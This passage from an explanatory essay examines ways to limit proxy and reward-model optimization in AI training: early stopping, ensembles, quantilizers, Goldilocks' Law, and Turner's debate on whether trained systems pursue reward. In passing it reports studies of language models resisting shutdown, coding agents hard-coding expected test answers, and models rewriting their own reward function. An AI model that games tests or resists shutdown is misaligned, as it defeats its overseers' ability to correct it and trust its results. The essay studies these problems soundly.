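These methods restrain training more reliably than a KL penalty on actions, at least where the base policy has wide experience. They help least when developers want a system to do something no existing policy has done, because the useful new states are then as unfamiliar as the dangerous ones.

### Stopping early

Developers can also stop optimizing. If Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning holds, a run that stops at half the distance to the peak still gets 85 percent of the peak gain, while one that goes twice the distance keeps 61 percent. A cautious guess about where to stop therefore loses fairly little of the gain when the curve has that shape.

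Neth notes that Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping for reinforcement learning, and he describes a similar strategy that he calls *chill optimization*. People build the best available proxy, optimize it until true value starts to fall, then look for a better proxy and repeat. They must be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it. For example, someone who wears a Fitbit for a few months and drops it when they feel no better is using this strategy.

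Chill optimization isn't guaranteed to find the best outcome, or even to improve anything, since true value might fall from the first step. Neth's main worry is that people often can't tell when things are getting worse. If value is complex and depends on things they can't measure, they may not know whether it is rising or falling.

The effects may also appear late. Suppose true quality peaks after 1,000 training steps and evidence of the decline appears 500 steps later. On Gao and colleagues' curve, the developers would stop with 89 percent of the peak gain. If the evidence took 1,700 steps to appear, they would lose nearly all of the gain.

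Even someone who sees a decline may misjudge its cause. In Neth's example, a natural disaster lowers true value while optimizing the proxy is doing good, so stopping would be a mistake. An unrelated improvement can also hide the damage that optimizing a proxy causes. Neth adds that, for AI, the strategy works only if a system lets people switch it off. He cites some evidence of language models resisting shutdown, though it isn't clear how much of this is role-play.

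A developer can limit proxy optimization by ending a training run early or capping the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling. How much this weakens the second premise depends on how well the developer can measure quality.

### Adding proxies and replacing them

Another approach is to train several reward models separately, as an *ensemble*, and use their lowest or average score, so that an answer has to score well on more than one of them. Suppose each of five models has a one-in-ten chance of overrating a bad answer. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate the same bad answer only once in 100,000 times. A search through 1,000 bad answers would then have only about a 1 percent chance of finding one that all five overrate.

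But if the five models share their errors, the ensemble is no better than one model, and the same search would almost certainly succeed. Reward models trained on similar data are likely to share some errors. Neth says that every proxy in a set can leave out something that matters if nobody can measure it. In Liu and colleagues' language model test, an ensemble achieved only slightly higher true reward than the reference policy, and its worst-case return was lower than that of their own method. An ensemble can score answers during training or at run time, but it improves the proxy without reducing the optimization pressure on it. It therefore addresses the argument's hidden assumption that human and AI proxies are about equally good.

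A more ambitious approach is to replace a failing proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy so that it always includes the features where a little more of a resource would do the most good and the least good, while the other features stay fixed. Suppose a person spends 7 hours on exercise, 2 with friends and 1 on reading, and the value of each activity is the logarithm of its hours. An extra minute is worth most for reading and least for exercise. The first proxy includes only those two activities, and maximizing it gives them 4 hours each. An extra minute is now worth most with friends, so the next proxy covers friends and exercise, which get 3 hours each. Further rounds approach an even split, which is the best outcome.

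Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The features outside the current proxy also have to stay constant, which is hard to ensure if nobody can measure them. He still thinks the broad lesson is right, because changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

Wang and colleagues worry more about what happens over many rounds. They hypothesize that models and the systems that evaluate them adapt to each other, and often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them. A developer who replaced a reward model each time it failed could end up with one whose remaining errors were hard to detect.

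### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

Laidlaw and colleagues also mention *quantilizers*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score and picks at random from some top fraction. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one option in 1,000 has the highest proxy score but a quality of −5, and that the proxy is exact for the others.

| Fraction sampled | Chance of a bad option | Average true quality |
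|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | −0.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | −5.0 |

Sampling from the proxy's top tenth of options makes each option at most ten times as likely as it was before, so expected harm can increase at most tenfold. This limit holds regardless of where the proxy's errors fall or how heavy their tail is, whereas a KL penalty guarantees no such limit.

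A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the starting distribution. If ordinary behaviour already carries a small chance of disaster, ten times that chance may be unacceptable. The protection also weakens when an agent applies the rule separately at each step, because ten choices from the top half can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,024 times as likely as before. Within those limits, a quantilizer is an exception to the second premise, and it works naturally at run time. However, it gives up the very best options, which a developer competing with others may not want to do.

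### Catastrophe and the Goldilocks result

All these restraints have drawbacks, so it matters how badly an unrestrained optimizer would do. Marklund and colleagues compare two uninformed baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the goal or the environment. A robot following it would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an extremely capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective and might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They define catastrophe as doing worse than a threshold between the two.

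Their claim that a safe proxy would need an impractical number of bits comes from a theorem that gives the minimum number of bits needed to keep such an agent above the threshold. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the outcomes fall into many groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know which one when writing the proxy. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in the attainable group, so the proxy has to score a safe outcome highest in enough of the groups.

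Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The designer then needs at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits for a million groups. That is less than 300 kilobytes, but it has to come from people's judgements. One comparison between two answers gives at most one bit about what people want, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, over seven times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used.

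Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for their power-grid coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are only illustrative. If safe outcomes are fairly common, picking one out takes far less information than describing it in full.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes with equal value, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem further assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable, but people probably form many of their wants around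 what the world can provide.

The proxy also has to be set in advance. Designers can usually patch a failure once they have found it, but Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many possible failures to rule out beforehand. They recommend studying systems that keep learning what people want.

They also prove a more hopeful result, *Goldilocks' Law*. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, optimizing some proxy within that limit at some level of pressure gives a better result than the best uninformed policy. They control the pressure with a KL penalty, and the table of penalties above shows the same rise and fall. The proof requires that the sets of policies and outcomes be finite and that the best uninformed policies could turn out to differ in true value.

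At very low optimization pressure, the gain in true value is roughly the pressure multiplied by the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies. Any proxy that is positively correlated with the goal across those policies will help at first. But this doesn't guarantee that a developer's proxy will help, and it doesn't establish how much pressure to apply or how large the gain will be.

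The two results together support the third premise, that stronger optimization brings more divergence, but neither shows that developers optimize that strongly. Marklund and colleagues say that penalties and early stopping are the usual ways to limit optimization. They add that many systems are trained by reinforcement learning, stopped early and then run with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing anything when people use it, and their theorem doesn't establish whether it is safe.

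### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Some researchers worry that a system with fixed parameters will still behave as if it were maximizing its reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this usually doesn't follow from training with reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about his argument, summarizes him as saying that the conclusion requires premises too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful systems.

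Turner argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it, which makes similar behaviour more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but that knowledge gives it no reason to seize the button, because its existing tendencies are directed at trash.

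Textbook theorems show that some learning algorithms end up with the reward-maximizing policy, but the theorems assume that the agent tries every option often enough. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in each training episode, it has only about a 1 percent chance of pressing it even once in 10,000 episodes. Turner also argues that we can't infer what a trained system cares about from what training selects for. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim.

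Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* only if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. Coding agents that write the expected test answers into their programs don't meet this definition, because they may have learned an unintended way of doing the task. In 2025 he argued that nearly all the reward hacking researchers had observed was of this kind. He pointed to the 2024 experiment on increasingly gameable tasks, in which models changed their own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

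But Turner also withdrew part of his original case, which assumed that a system would develop other aims before it learned about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early and be reinforced like any others. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

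According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is strongest for algorithms that plan, such as a program that predicts the reward from each possible action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Turner limited his original argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without such planning. Adding planning or search to a language model makes it more like the systems Gwern describes.

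The more important reply to the second premise is that training can push a proxy hard even if the trained model has no interest in reward. Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell under optimization in models they thought incapable of deliberately manipulating their scorer. A training algorithm that favoured high-scoring answers was enough to cause the decline. Best-of-n sampling also selects for the proxy score, whatever the model's dispositions.

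Turner's argument therefore doesn't undermine the premise for training or for search against a score, but it does weaken the further claim that a trained model will go on maximizing its proxy wherever it is used. A coding agent with a habit of exploiting tests may cheat mainly in situations like those it trained on, whereas one that pursued reward for its own sake would look for ways to get it in unfamiliar situations, including ways its training never rewarded. Studies in which models reason about their scorer don't show which kind of model these are, since a model might mention reward because it wants it, because it is trying to do the task well, or because it has read that AI systems talk that way.

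### People as evidence about learning from reward

Turner and Quintin Pope also argue that researchers neglect humans as evidence about how learning systems acquire values. People learn partly from reward signals in the brain, yet most don't devote their lives to producing those signals. Someone who cares about their family or work may avoid a drug because they know it would be intensely rewarding and expect addiction to change what they care about. Such people would be hard to explain if reward had to become the aim of any system that learns from it.

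Whether human learning is a good guide to much more capable machines depends on whether the same mechanism is at work in both. A difference in capability doesn't rule this out. The aerodynamics of bird flight also applies to aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can. The common objection that humans are a messy product of evolution therefore doesn't settle the question, but researchers don't yet understand how people form values well enough to be sure whether the mechanism is the same.

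There are at least two reasons to expect language models to differ from people. People come to love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, if they ever do, while a language model learns about reward before its reinforcement learning starts. People also have some control over what they learn from. They can avoid a drug, for example, and never receive the reward that would change them. Developers choose a model's training tasks and apply the updates, so the model has no comparable way to avoid a flawed reward model, though its behaviour still affects which rewards it receives.

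The human evidence is also mixed. Addicts sometimes pursue a reward at the expense of nearly everything else, and people differ greatly in how much they care about others. This evidence shows that learning from reward need not produce a reward maximizer, but not how often it would produce one in machines.

Even if Turner and Pope are right, their evidence is about which dispositions reward creates, and it provides little information about how strongly a training process optimizes. Two people could get the same encouraging buzz from their Fitbits every day for a year, and one might come to love walking and leave the device at home while the other might cancel dinner to reach the target.
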